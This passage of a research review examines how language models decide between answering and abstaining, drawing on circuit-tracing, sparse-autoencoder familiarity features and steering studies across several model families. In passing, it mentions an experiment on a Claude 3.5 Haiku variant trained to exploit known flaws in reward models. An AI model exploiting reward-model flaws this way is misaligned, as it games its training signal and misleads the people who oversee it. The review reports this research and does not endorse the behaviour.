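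The "unknown name" result is the clearest conflict between the graph and the model. According to the graph, the "unknown name" features promote the "can't answer" features, so making them much more active on the Jordan question should have produced an apology. The researchers could not get one before the intervention broke the model. Inhibition from the network's stored information about Jordan may have been too strong to overcome. The "unknown name" features may also represent something other than unfamiliarity, since they are active on last names in general. Or they may track unfamiliarity but have little control over abstention, as Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found for a signal in Gemma 2 that separates invented names from real ones.

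Ameisen and colleagues give a more general reason for such conflicts. A transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP sublayers, but it can do so by a different computation from the network's. When they made the same change in the substitute and in the real model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). The differences grew considerably over further layers, so a circuit that spans several layers is less certain than any one of its connections. Lindsey and colleagues accordingly say that their features and connections "capture only a part of the story", and rely most on changes in what the model writes.

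Two other limits matter for abstention. The method does poorly on unusual prompts with obscure names, because the transcoder is less likely to have learned features for them and error terms then dominate the graph. It is also worse at explaining why a model didn't do something than why it did, and a confabulation is a case where the model didn't abstain. Jordan and Batkin are convenient subjects because one is extremely famous and the other doesn't exist. The choice between answering and guessing is harder for people the model has learned only a little about, and the graphs are least informative in those cases.

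The interventions are good evidence that the "can't answer" features can make Claude 3.5 Haiku decline, and that the known-answer features can stop it from declining. They are weaker evidence that the "unknown name" features have much effect in ordinary use, and they don't measure how much of the model's usual abstention depends on this circuit.

### Four senses of "default"

Lindsey and colleagues write that the "can't answer" features are active by default for any Human/Assistant prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, says more broadly that in Claude, "refusal to answer is the default behavior". Calling a behaviour a default could mean that it needs no particular input, that the Assistant format switches it on, that pretraining produces it, or that the model does it most often. Each of these can be true or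 false independently of the others.

The sentence about Batkin without the Assistant format helps to tell them apart. Given "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "Pickleball" and a short description of the sport. The researchers describe the model here as operating as a base model, but they used the weights of the fine-tuned chat model and only left out the conversation labels.

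The comparison is flawed because the wording changed along with the format. One prompt is a question, and the other is an unfinished sentence ending in "the sport of", which leaves little room for "I don't know". A cleaner test would keep the question word for word and remove only the labels. The completion also shows only whether the model answered or declined, not how active the "can't answer" features were.

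The graph doesn't show a constant push towards declining, which would be present in every text and need no particular input. The activity of each feature in the graph is a sum of contributions from other parts of the network, and for the "can't answer" features those contributions come from the conversation format and the name. The pickleball completion is also evidence against a strong constant push, because the model guessed there even though the name was just as unfamiliar. There could still be a weak push that the features for sport overcame.

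The evidence best supports calling the "can't answer" features a default of the Assistant format. The graph has direct positive connections from the Assistant features to the "can't answer" features, and without the format the model guessed. Lindsey and colleagues also describe a smaller default within this one. A general feature for names activates the "unknown name" features, which stay active unless features for a familiar person inhibit them.

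Still, the claim covers any Human/Assistant prompt but rests on connections in a few graphs. A broader check could follow another experiment in the same paper, which used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the networks that score a model's responses during reinforcement learning. A feature for these flaws was active in all 100 of the short prompts they tried in the Assistant format, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the format. The same count for the "can't answer" features would show whether they are also on for a request such as "write a poem about rain", which doesn't ask for a fact.

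Lindsey and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning linked the Human/Assistant format to the feature for reward-model flaws because tying the idea to the Assistant character was the simplest mechanism available. They don't apply this reasoning to the "can't answer" features, but it carries over fairly well. The format's connection to these features acts much like a constant increase in the logit of an abstention, and inhibition from known answers then makes the abstention selective.

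The network might mark familiar names and leave unfamiliar ones unmarked because training can give it features for names that occur often, such as Michael Jordan's, but not for every name absent from its training data. If the features for familiar people cancel a general response to names, the network needs to store information only about those people. A Bloom filter similarly rejects items by default, although it wrongly accepts some from outside the set. Storing nothing about unfamiliar names would let the network abstain selectively with few resources, but it doesn't make abstaining take fewer resources than guessing.

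The paper that supplies the default account also agrees with the learned account, since Lindsey and colleagues call hallucination "in some sense a 'natural' behavior" that fine-tuning mitigates. A pretrained network has learned that a sentence like the one about Batkin usually ends with the name of a sport, and without further information it has to guess which one. The two accounts are therefore compatible for this model. Fine-tuning may have built the tendency to abstain, and within a conversation that tendency may now be on until something switches it off.

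The pickleball completion supports this only indirectly, because the model had already been fine-tuned. It shows that training the Assistant to abstain did not make the network abstain in all text. It doesn't show what the network did before fine-tuning, or which parts of the circuit already existed. The distinction between familiar and unfamiliar names, for example, could easily come from pretraining even if its connection to an apology does not.

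If "default" means the most frequent behaviour, whether abstaining is a model's default depends on what people ask it. On the benchmark *KGHaluBench*, Claude Sonnet 4, a later model from the same company, declined about half of the questions. A user who asks only about famous people and well-known events might almost never see it decline. The "can't answer" features could be on by default even then, with the known-answer features overriding them nearly every time. A model could also abstain often without being set to abstain by default, if it reliably detected unfamiliar names and was asked about many of them. Of the four questions about Batkin, Jordan, Batson and Karpathy, two led the model to abstain and two to answer, but the researchers chose them to illustrate a mechanism, so the even split doesn't show how often the model abstains.

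The distinction between these senses affects how confabulation can be explained. On the default account, the model confabulates when the tendency to decline is wrongly overridden, which may be what happened with Karpathy. But the pickleball completion is also a confabulation, and it can be explained without such an error, because the tendency to decline was apparently too weak to need overriding without the conversation format. The default account can therefore explain at most the confabulations made by the Assistant.

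### Declining in character

The "I don't know" path responds to more than missing knowledge. In a note on early results in the August 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Isaac Kauvar told Claude 3.5 Haiku to be a preschool student and answer directly, then asked for the square root of 27. The model replied that it didn't know, that this sounded like a big math problem for grown-ups, and that it would rather play with blocks or color. With no such instruction, or when told to be a graduate student, it correctly answered 3√3.

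An attribution graph suggests how the role produced the abstention. The words "preschool student" activated features for children of preschool age, although the prompt didn't mention an age or use the word "child". These led to features for speaking as a child and for playing a role, which increased the activity of "I don't know" features. This result rests on a single graph, and Anthropic asks readers to treat results in this series like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. The "I don't know" features may also differ from the "can't answer" features in the Batkin question.

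The role did not make the model decline everything, since as a preschool student it still gave the square root of 25. The difference seems to involve a feature that Kauvar labels "cannot easily be solved", which is active for the square root of 27 but not for 25. This feature was also active when the model answered correctly as a graduate student, so it takes both the role and an apparently hard problem to produce "I don't know". When Kauvar artificially raised the feature on the square root of 25, the child character became more likely to decline.

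The model could work out the square root of 27 but abstained while playing a child, which is an exception to the simplest form of the default account. A feature's activity depends on the sum of its inputs, so the exception can be explained if the role adds enough positive input to outweigh the inhibition. In that case, activity in these features depends on which character the network is playing as well as on what it doesn't know. The Assistant is also a character, shaped by fine-tuning, and the push to decline that comes with the conversation format may be one of its traits, just as not knowing square roots is a trait of the child.

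## Recognising a name and knowing the answer

In the circuit that Lindsey and colleagues traced, features for familiar names suppress the apology. Whether the model abstains at the right times therefore depends on what these features track. They could track familiarity (the name came up often in the training text), knowledge (the network has stored facts about the person or thing named), or reliability (the answer the model is about to give is right).

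Recognising a name and knowing the answer mostly go together, because names that appear often in training data tend to appear alongside facts about the people. But a footballer's name may appear in thousands of match reports without his date of birth appearing once. A network may also have stored a fact and still answer wrongly, as in the Karpathy example, or have stored nothing and guess correctly. A familiarity signal is therefore only a proxy for what selective abstention requires.

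Missing facts and badly recalled ones also respond differently to steering. *HACK* (2025) sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly. On two standard sets of factual questions, steering the attention heads corrected some errors where the model had the knowledge. It did not help where the knowledge was absent, since steering cannot supply a fact that the network never learned.

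### The familiarity signal in Gemma 2

Later work on name recognition builds on a paper that Ferrando and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They took the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata and had Gemma 2 complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

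They then read the residual stream at the last token of each name and recorded which sparse autoencoder features were active. Each feature got a separation score. For detecting unknown names, it is

separation = share of unknown names on which the feature is active − share of known names on which it is active.

A feature that is active on 70% of unknown players and 10% of known ones would score 0.6 on players. To find features that work for names in general, Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four types. If the same feature scored 0.5 on films, 0.55 on songs and 0.3 on cities, its overall score would be 0.3. They also excluded features active on more than 2% of random tokens.

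In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the best scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The top feature for unknown names is active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the song "Turquoise Submarine". It is also active on "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of Michael Jordan, about whom the network has stored many facts. This suggests that the feature responds to unfamiliar strings as well as to missing facts.

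The labelling method cannot show whether the features track recognising a name or knowing the answer. A name counts as known if the model can state two true facts about it, but the names that pass are also the ones the model has met most often. And the label applies to the name rather than to each question about it, so a player can count as known even if the model gets his birthplace wrong. Ferrando and colleagues also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name features were more active on these songs and the known-name features less active, but the models would neither recognise new songs nor know facts about them, so this test doesn't separate the two either.

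The steering experiment tested the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on 100 questions about unknown names, although the features came from the base version. Adding the unknown-name direction made the model abstain on nearly all the questions, while adding the known-name direction lowered abstention only slightly. The second result fits poorly with the default account, under which a false sign of familiarity should switch abstention off. Even without steering, the model declined some questions about every type of name, so abstention could have fallen further.

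In a third intervention, Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction. Abstention fell sharply, suggesting that it ordinarily depends on this signal. Che and Li later tested a much narrower change on 148 questions about unknown names. They set the feature to its value on a matched question about a known name, but only at the name's last token. This removed about 7% of the difference in abstention between questions about known and unknown names, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

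The two results can both be right, because the edited weights affect every token and many layers. Che and Li found a similar gap with a separate direction for refusing instructions. A change at one token lowered refusals by 6 percentage points, while removing the direction everywhere lowered them by 45. The model may therefore depend on the feature's direction somewhere without depending on the feature's value at the name.

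### What else the signal does

A familiarity signal can be useful to a network that never abstains. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads in Gemma 2 that carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-name feature reduced this attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-name feature increased it. So the signal seems to regulate recall, which would help a base model continue text.

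The familiarity features have less influence on what the model says about its own knowledge. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know the movie…?" and required a yes or no, it tended to answer yes even for films it knew nothing about. Steering with the features shifted the answer only slightly in the expected direction.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that predicts whether an answer will be right. They compared right and wrong answers from Gemma 2B, an older chat model with 18 layers, leaving out the questions it declined to answer. They measured the model's internal activity at the last token before each answer. One feature in layer 13 predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, this feature is active on phrases about missing information, such as a statement that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

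This uncertainty feature may not be separate from familiarity. The wrong answers were disproportionately about unfamiliar names, almost by definition, so a feature that detected only unfamiliar names would also partly predict errors. A test of reliability would have to compare right and wrong answers about equally familiar names. The original comparison also left out basketball players because the model declined nearly every question about them.

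### One thing with two names

A cleaner way to separate familiarity from knowledge is to ask about the same thing using a common name and a less common one. Che and Li did this with pairs such as "What genre is *Battlefield Play4Free*?" and "What genre is BFP4F?", which refer to the same video game. Over 500 pairs, Gemma 2 2B's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. The common names also raised the activity of the known-name feature.

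Che and Li then copied that feature's value from the common-name question into the rare-name one. Accuracy changed by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.0 to 1.6). When they copied the whole residual stream at the same token, accuracy rose by 10.6 points, nearly the full gain. The feature goes up when the name is familiar, but the information that leads to the right answer was therefore in other parts of the stream at that token.

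Another result from the same study better supports familiarity as a cause of abstention. A single feature may capture only part of what the network represents, so Che and Li also averaged the activations separately over known and unknown names and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, they took the activation's value along this direction from a question about an unknown name and put it into a matched question about a known one. This value, which occurs on real inputs, reproduced 89% of the natural difference in abstention.

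The reverse swap removed only 7% of the difference in Llama, so the model has other ways to abstain when this one is blocked. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern, with the first swap removing 27% and the reverse swap 61%. Unfamiliar names seem to lead to abstention in both models, but they do so in different ways, and no single feature accounts for the link.

### The signal in a larger model

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino repeated the search in Qwen3.6-27B, which has more than ten times as many parameters as Gemma 2 2B. The best single feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.814 (95% interval 0.731 to 0.898). The interval is wide, so the sample was evidently small. An ordinary linear probe reached 0.887, but the difference could be due to chance. The sparse autoencoder made the signal easier to interpret but not more accurate.

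Steering that one feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Vicentino then ablated the 200 top-ranked features, about 0.3% of the autoencoder's total. Wrong answers about known names rose from 62% to 77%, and right ones fell from 8% to 0%, as graded by another model. Without that grading, the ablation could easily have passed for a success, because its effect was large compared with that of ablating random sets of the same size.

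Vicentino concludes that the intervention induced hallucinations. It may instead have damaged recall, which would fit the effect on attention in Gemma 2, since a network that no longer treats a name as familiar may retrieve less about it. Even before any ablation, the model correctly answered only 8% of the questions about known names, so in this test recognising a name rarely meant knowing the answer.

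### Recognition without reliability in the Bielik models

Bielik is a family of Polish language models. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka (2026) tested four of them, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, on athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Each prompt was a question in Polish, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence."

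The study measured familiarity at the last token of the prompt, both with a linear probe and by the spread of activity across the neurons of an MLP sublayer. The second measure needs labelled examples only to pick the best layer. For athletes, Brzezinka also collected five answers per name and had Claude models grade them. The AUROCs for athletes, as ranges over the four models, were as follows.

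| Comparison | Linear probe | Spread of activity |
|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented names | 0.99–1.00 | 0.95–0.98 |
| Famous and obscure real names | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 |
| Obscure real and invented names | 0.82–0.91 | 0.70–0.82 |
| Right and wrong answers about famous names | 0.58–0.93 | 0.68–0.78 |

The comparison between famous and obscure real names is the best evidence that the signal tracks familiarity. Invented names may contain odd letter combinations that make them identifiable, but the obscure athletes have ordinary Polish names. The activations do reflect some of that oddness, since the models also separated obscure names from invented ones, though less well.

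Chance is higher than 0.5 here because choosing the best of many layers produces a good score even when the labels are meaningless. After shuffling the labels, Brzezinka still got scores up to about 0.70–0.74 in the comparison of famous and invented names. The last row of the table uses half as many names, so most of its scores are not clearly better than chance. The exception may be the probe on the 11-billion-parameter model, at 0.93, but that score rests on only nine famous athletes about whom the model made mistakes.

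Recognition was already near its ceiling in the smallest model, whereas correct answers became more common as the models grew. At 1.5 billion parameters, none of the 42 famous athletes had all five answers passed by a strict judge. In the larger models, 2, 10 and 19 did. The strict judge also failed answers that the 64-token limit cut short. With a more lenient judge, which tolerated omissions but not significant invented achievements, the four counts were 6, 16, 24 and 33. In a typical error, the model identified Lewandowski correctly but added a world championship that he never won.

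Small models can therefore recognise a person's name even when they can say little that is true about that person. However, the recognition test was easy because it compared very famous people with invented ones, so it cannot show whether larger models also make finer distinctions.

Comparing a model's answers to the same question predicted mistakes better. Brzezinka measured how much the meaning varied across the five samples, much as Farquhar and colleagues do, and this predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.87 in the three larger models. But the test covered all 126 athletes, including the obscure and invented ones, so the method succeeded partly because of unfamiliar names. The test does not show how well the method finds errors about famous athletes.

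The models almost never abstained. An audit of 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them obscure or invented, found two refusals and one hedged reply. Both refusals came from the 11-billion-parameter model. The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged "I don't know", and Brzezinka did not try the question without it. But Gemma-4-12B, a newer Google model, got the same prompts and declined in all five samples for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones. It did so for only 7 of the famous ones.

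### From famous or invented to degrees of fame

If the signal tracks exposure, it should rise gradually with how often a name appeared in the training text. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, tested this on twelve models from four families, using 1,200 real Polish names and 240 invented ones matched to them in token length. Brzezinka sorted the real names into ten equal groups by how many views their Polish Wikipedia pages had received over a year.

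The measure was the rank correlation between names' familiarity scores and their page views, which is 1 when the two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.57 in Bielik-11B, 0.11 in Qwen3-14B and 0.09 in Gemma-4-12B. The correlation stayed near zero in Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, so size alone did not explain the difference.

Training on Polish text seems to matter more. PLLuM is a family of models adapted to Polish through further pretraining. The correlation rose from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it, and from 0.10 in Mistral NeMo 12B to 0.28 in its PLLuM counterpart. The additional Polish text apparently made these networks more sensitive to how common Polish names are, as one would expect of a record of exposure.

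The share of correct answers followed the same gradient in Bielik-11B, from 6% in the least-viewed group to 68% in the most-viewed. Familiarity also helped predict the model's errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of name. The signal might contain some information about stored facts, or it might only measure exposure better than page views do, since recent visits to a Wikipedia page are a rough guide to what a model read in training.

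Changing the language of the question had little effect. With the same Polish names, a probe trained on "Kim jest…?" and applied to "Who is…?" kept 96–101% of its AUROC in the Bielik and Gemma-4 models. On names the probe had not seen in training, it kept 98–100% in Bielik but 74–93% in Gemma-4. In Bielik, at least, the signal depends much more on the name than on the wording around it.

### The same signal with and without abstention

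Gemma-4-12B was the only model in that study that abstained, so Brzezinka used it for the steering experiment, with the same three groups of 42 athletes. The steering direction was the average activation at layer 30 of 48 on famous names minus the average on the other two groups.

| Names | Abstention without steering | Push | Abstention with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 24% | Towards unfamiliar, strength 24 | 100% |
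| Obscure real | 81% | Towards familiar, strength 8 | 0% |
| Invented | 64% | Towards familiar, strength 8 | 0% |

When pushed towards "familiar", the model wrote fluent biographies of people who don't exist. The default account predicts this result, which was largely absent in Gemma 2 2B. The interventions were also milder than the earlier ones. By Brzezinka's formula, the added vector was about 13% as long as the residual stream at strength 8 and about 39% at strength 24, compared with about 200% for Ferrando and colleagues. Random directions at the same strengths produced gibberish.

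However, the pushes acted on every token, including the answer tokens as the model wrote them. They therefore show that a familiarity direction can control abstention in Gemma-4-12B, but not that the signal at the end of the question normally does. Brzezinka also tested the direction on the same athletes used to estimate it.

Without steering, the familiarity signal explains only some of Gemma-4-12B's choices. Among the famous athletes, the few that the model declined were mostly those with the lowest familiarity (AUROC 0.955). Among obscure and invented names, familiarity hardly predicted refusals. The kind of question also mattered. On real names from the larger dataset, the model declined 52–64% of the time for people, depending on their profession, and 3% for cities. Brzezinka reads this as a habit of caution about biographies, in addition to the familiarity signal.

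Other models have the signal but don't use it. In the same dataset, the largest Bielik, Qwen3 and PLLuM models gave 1,600 answers each and never refused. Galeone and colleagues found a similar range with questions such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" Gemma 2 2B made up answers to about 70% of them, while Llama 3.2 1B abstained on all of them.

In Gemma 2 2B, a probe separated the invented names from real ones perfectly from layer 5 on. Galeone and colleagues also built one direction from words that open cautious replies, such as "Unfortunately", and another from words that open refusals. The two directions were about 83 degrees apart. This angle does not explain why Gemma confabulates, since it was about as wide in Llama 3.2 1B. A model can detect an unfamiliar name without taking the separate step of declining to answer.

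### How firm the evidence is

Much of the 2026 evidence comes from small preprints, and several have a single author. The two Polish studies share an author and part of their data, so they aren't independent. Claude models graded the answers in both. A GPT model rechecked a fifth of the verdicts on real names in the second study and agreed with about 90% of them, but no non-Claude model checked the counts of 0 to 19 athletes. The steering result comes from one model, Gemma-4-12B, and one type of name. Galeone and colleagues mostly used 20 to 55 questions per condition.

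These limits affect some findings more than others. Ferrando, Che and Li, Galeone, Vicentino and Brzezinka all separated familiar from unfamiliar names, using different datasets and several families of models, so that result does not depend on any one study. The effect is also usually large. Correct answers increase too steeply across the Bielik models to be explained by grading noise, though the exact size of the increase depends on the judge.

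The failure to find a signal of reliability is much weaker evidence, because a test on 42 famous athletes could easily miss a real but moderate signal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026), another single-author preprint, used more questions and a stricter comparison. Kazei measured how much better a probe predicts whether an answer will be right than the question's text alone does, since the topic or a date may already show that a question is hard.

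In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat the best text-only prediction by 2.4 percentage points, which is within the noise. In Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other question sets, and the probe kept most of its accuracy above the majority guess when Kazei moved it between datasets. So at least one small model seems to carry a usable sign of whether its answer will be right.

Some of Llama's advantage could still come from familiarity. The activations reveal how often a name appeared in training and the words of a question don't, so a signal of familiarity alone would also beat a text-only prediction. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had answered confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe nothing similar. Only one model in the comparison is known to have had this training, so it is only a plausible explanation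 for Llama's advantage.

### What a cheap signal of exposure can catch

A familiarity signal takes little computation. Galeone and colleagues could tell invented names from real ones with 83% accuracy from the length of the name's input vector alone, before any layer had run.

Recognising names also takes little storage, because one record covers every question about a name. For 1,000 names with 20 facts each, tracking names would take about 2,500 bits and tracking each fact separately about 50,000, at the 2.5 bits per item that Guo and Li's formula gives for a 10% error rate. But because the record is the same for every question about a name, the model can't use it to distinguish the questions it can answer from the ones it can't.

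The Bielik results give an idea of how many faulty answers would remain if a model abstained by familiarity. A model that did this perfectly would decline to answer about all 84 obscure and invented athletes and answer about the 42 famous ones. By the lenient judge's count, the 1.5-billion-parameter model would still give at least one faulty answer in five for 36 of the famous athletes, and the 11-billion-parameter model would do so for 9. Both models recognise names almost equally well, but abstaining by familiarity works much better for the larger one because it has stored more facts and is more likely to have them for a name it recognises.

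Questions without an unfamiliar name are a harder case. Kazei's benchmark includes 153 questions about real but obscure facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars. Nothing in that question is unfamiliar, but Qwen3-1.7B named the wrong actor. It got about two-thirds of the obscure questions wrong and abstained on none. All 147 of its abstentions were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Kazei wrote many of them to provoke refusals, so the number of abstentions means little. The pattern is more informative, because the model abstained only when the question contained a visible cue and not when it merely lacked the fact.

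A model can also fail to abstain when an invented name sounds plausible. In tests by Galeone and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B abstained on 40% of questions about places with obviously made-up names, such as Karvistan, but on only 13% of questions like "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?"

Fame alone does not seem to explain confabulation. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists, only one of whom fitted the question. In every model setting, errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, falling in one case from 34.19% to 17.40%. The paper attributes the errors to a more specific association between a name and an attribute, such as a field or an award, which can outweigh the detail that decides the question.

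The test is only limited evidence about abstention, because it offered two candidates and the models may have known enough about the famous one to rule them out. But it points to a source of error that a better familiarity signal would not remove.

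## Whether the push to answer comes before the push to abstain

In ten open chat models, Nguyen and colleagues describe a push to answer that builds up through most of the network's layers and a push to abstain that arrives near the end, where it is often too weak to change the outcome. Abstaining would then be a correction to answering, which looks like the reverse of the default account, where answering overrides abstaining.

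### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues divide the vocabulary into two sets. The abstaining set has 17 tokens that open an admission of ignorance, such as "I", "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot". Every other token counts as answering. To choose the 17, they ran the models on 1,000 unanswerable questions that they used for nothing else, and collected the first tokens of replies that matched standard phrases for declining. Crowd workers then checked each token together with the words that followed it. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

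Δ(x) = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token.

If "Yes" has a logit of 21 and "I" has 19, and these are the highest logits in their respective sets, the margin is +2 and the model should answer. If the margin is negative, the model should abstain.

The final residual stream is a sum of what the components wrote to it, so the margin is a sum too:

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + …

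Each v is the contribution of one attention head or MLP sublayer, and κ collects the input embedding and constant terms. A component's v is the dot product of the vector it wrote and the difference between the two output vectors that produce the competing tokens' logits. The sum is exact if the network's final rescaling stays fixed at its original value.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The benchmark labels this unanswerable because it is an open research problem, but Llama 3.2 3B answered yes. Its margin of +7.94 makes the best answering token about 2,800 times as probable as the best abstaining one. The table adds up the 20 largest contributions from the components that Nguyen and colleagues selected. The model's 28 layers are numbered 0 to 27.

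| Layers | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 10–18 | +0.78 | +0.78 |
| 19 (one MLP sublayer) | +8.27 | +9.05 |
| 21 | −2.64 | +6.41 |
| 23–24 | +2.76 | +9.17 |
| 25–26 | −2.19 | +6.98 |
| 27 | −2.45 | +4.53 |

The remaining +3.41 comes from the rest of the network and from κ. The total peaks at layer 24 and then falls by half but stays well above zero, a pattern Nguyen and colleagues call accumulating and then undercorrecting.

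### Finding the components with gates

A large contribution doesn't prove that a component matters, because other components may compensate when it is removed. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adapted a method developed for attention heads in *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025). The original method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 (closed) and 1 (open). Training adjusts only the gates, not the network's weights, to improve performance on some task.

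A gate that ends up open is ambiguous, since the head may be useful or may make no difference. Nam and colleagues resolve this by continuing the training twice from the same point, once with slight pressure to open every gate and once with slight pressure to close them. They call a head "facilitating" if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and "interfering" if its gate stays closed under pressure to open, because the model does the task better without that head. The gates of irrelevant heads open or close according to the pressure.

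Nguyen and colleagues added gates for the MLP sublayers and changed the task, so that the gates learn to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They call a component commitment-promoting if its gate stays open under pressure to close, and abstention-promoting if its gate stays closed under pressure to open. Together, these components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit.

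A component's role may depend on the rest of the network. Nam and colleagues found that 84% of heads helped or interfered in at least one run, but few did so in every run, and the same head could do either depending on which others were active. Nguyen and colleagues kept only components that had the same role in at least eight of ten runs. They also searched only the 72 to 87 components per model whose contributions looked most promising. This could have missed components that act indirectly, but quadrupling the pool changed little. In Gemma 4B, the larger pool covers nearly the whole network and added three components to the original 36.

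### Ten models and three benchmarks

The models have 3 to 14 billion parameters and come from the Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Ministral and Phi-4 families. Each model got 1,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, from each of three benchmarks. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems or future events. SQuAD 2.0 supplies a passage and asks a plausible question that the passage may not answer. MuSiQue requires facts from several documents, and its unanswerable questions lack one of those documents.

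The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Yet the models answered 27% of the unanswerable questions, from 11% for Qwen 9B to 41% for Gemma 4B. The circuit contained a median of 5.2% of a model's heads and MLP sublayers. The sum of the circuit's contributions and κ alone had the same sign as the full margin on 88% of held-out questions.

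Two results support the claim that answering comes first. One comes from running totals like those in the table. Even on questions that the model correctly declined, the totals rose until about 80% of the network's depth, then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, they rose until about 90% and then also fell.

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the components that promote commitment and those that promote abstention. In all ten models, more commitment-promoting than abstention-promoting components had appeared by 60% of the depth, but the numbers were nearly equal by the end. They write that the early lead was more than two to one in every model, but their figures show this for only four. In the other six, the ratio was between 1.2 and 1.9. On average, the abstention-promoting components come later than the commitment-promoting ones by 14% of the network's depth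 (four to five layers) in Llama 8B, but by only 2% (less than one layer) in Gemma 4B.

### Removing "commitment" made the models answer more

If the labels are right, a model without its commitment-promoting components should abstain more often. Nguyen and colleagues removed each group in turn and measured the share of all held-out questions for which the reply changed.

| Components removed | Abstentions that became answers | Answers that became abstentions |
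|---|---|---|
| Commitment-promoting | 31.7% | 3.4% |
| Abstention-promoting | 17.1% | 7.8% |

About half of the replies were initially abstentions, so removing the commitment-promoting components turned roughly three in five abstentions into answers. Gemma 4B was the only model in which the removal produced more new abstentions than new answers. The average in the second row seems to fit the labels better, but it depends on Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In the other eight models, removing the abstention-promoting components turned 9.2% of replies into answers and 9.5% into abstentions.

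How the method sorts components can explain the first row. A component's label depends on whether it contributes more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes towards answering. Nguyen and colleagues state this and give the third case below as an illustration. The other cases are hypothetical and show what else the rule implies.

| Contribution on answerable questions | Contribution on unanswerable questions | Difference | Label |
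|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | Commitment-promoting |
| 0 | −2.0 | +2.0 | Commitment-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | −1.2 | Abstention-promoting |
| −2.0 | −2.0 | 0 | Irrelevant |

A component that is inactive when the model can answer and pushes towards declining when it can't would ordinarily be called an abstention mechanism. Here it counts as commitment-promoting, even though removing it would turn abstentions into answers. Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation of the removals partly supports this view. They conclude that the commitment-promoting components separate the two kinds of question, since removing them lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 for random components and 0.03 for the abstention-promoting ones.

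The sorting rule also makes the circuit a poor test of the default account. A constant push to decline contributes equally to both kinds of question, so the method would discard it as irrelevant however strong it was. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are of the second kind in the table, because features for known answers suppress them when the model can answer. If one of the ten models contained the whole Haiku circuit, the method would label its parts commitment-promoting or leave them out. The models could therefore still have an early mechanism for declining, even though the method finds that commitment-promoting components come earlier.

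### Whether the correction is too weak

On the held-out questions, the models declined 32.0% of the answerable questions and answered 29.6% of the unanswerable ones. A correction that was usually too weak would instead leave few false abstentions and many false commitments. In the averages over all the questions, the balance between the two errors differed greatly between benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
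|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

"Undercorrection" describes the SQuAD 2.0 results fairly well. On MuSiQue, however, four of the ten models declined more than half of the answerable questions, so the push to abstain was, if anything, too strong.

The prompts may have affected this balance. The paper doesn't print them, but some of the 17 abstaining tokens suggest that the instructions may have offered abstaining as an option. A chat model would rarely begin its reply to a plain question with "Unanswerable", "Insufficient" or "Indeterminate". Offering that option would probably increase the number of false abstentions. It could also make some heads push towards declining whether or not the question has an answer, because they carry the instruction forward.

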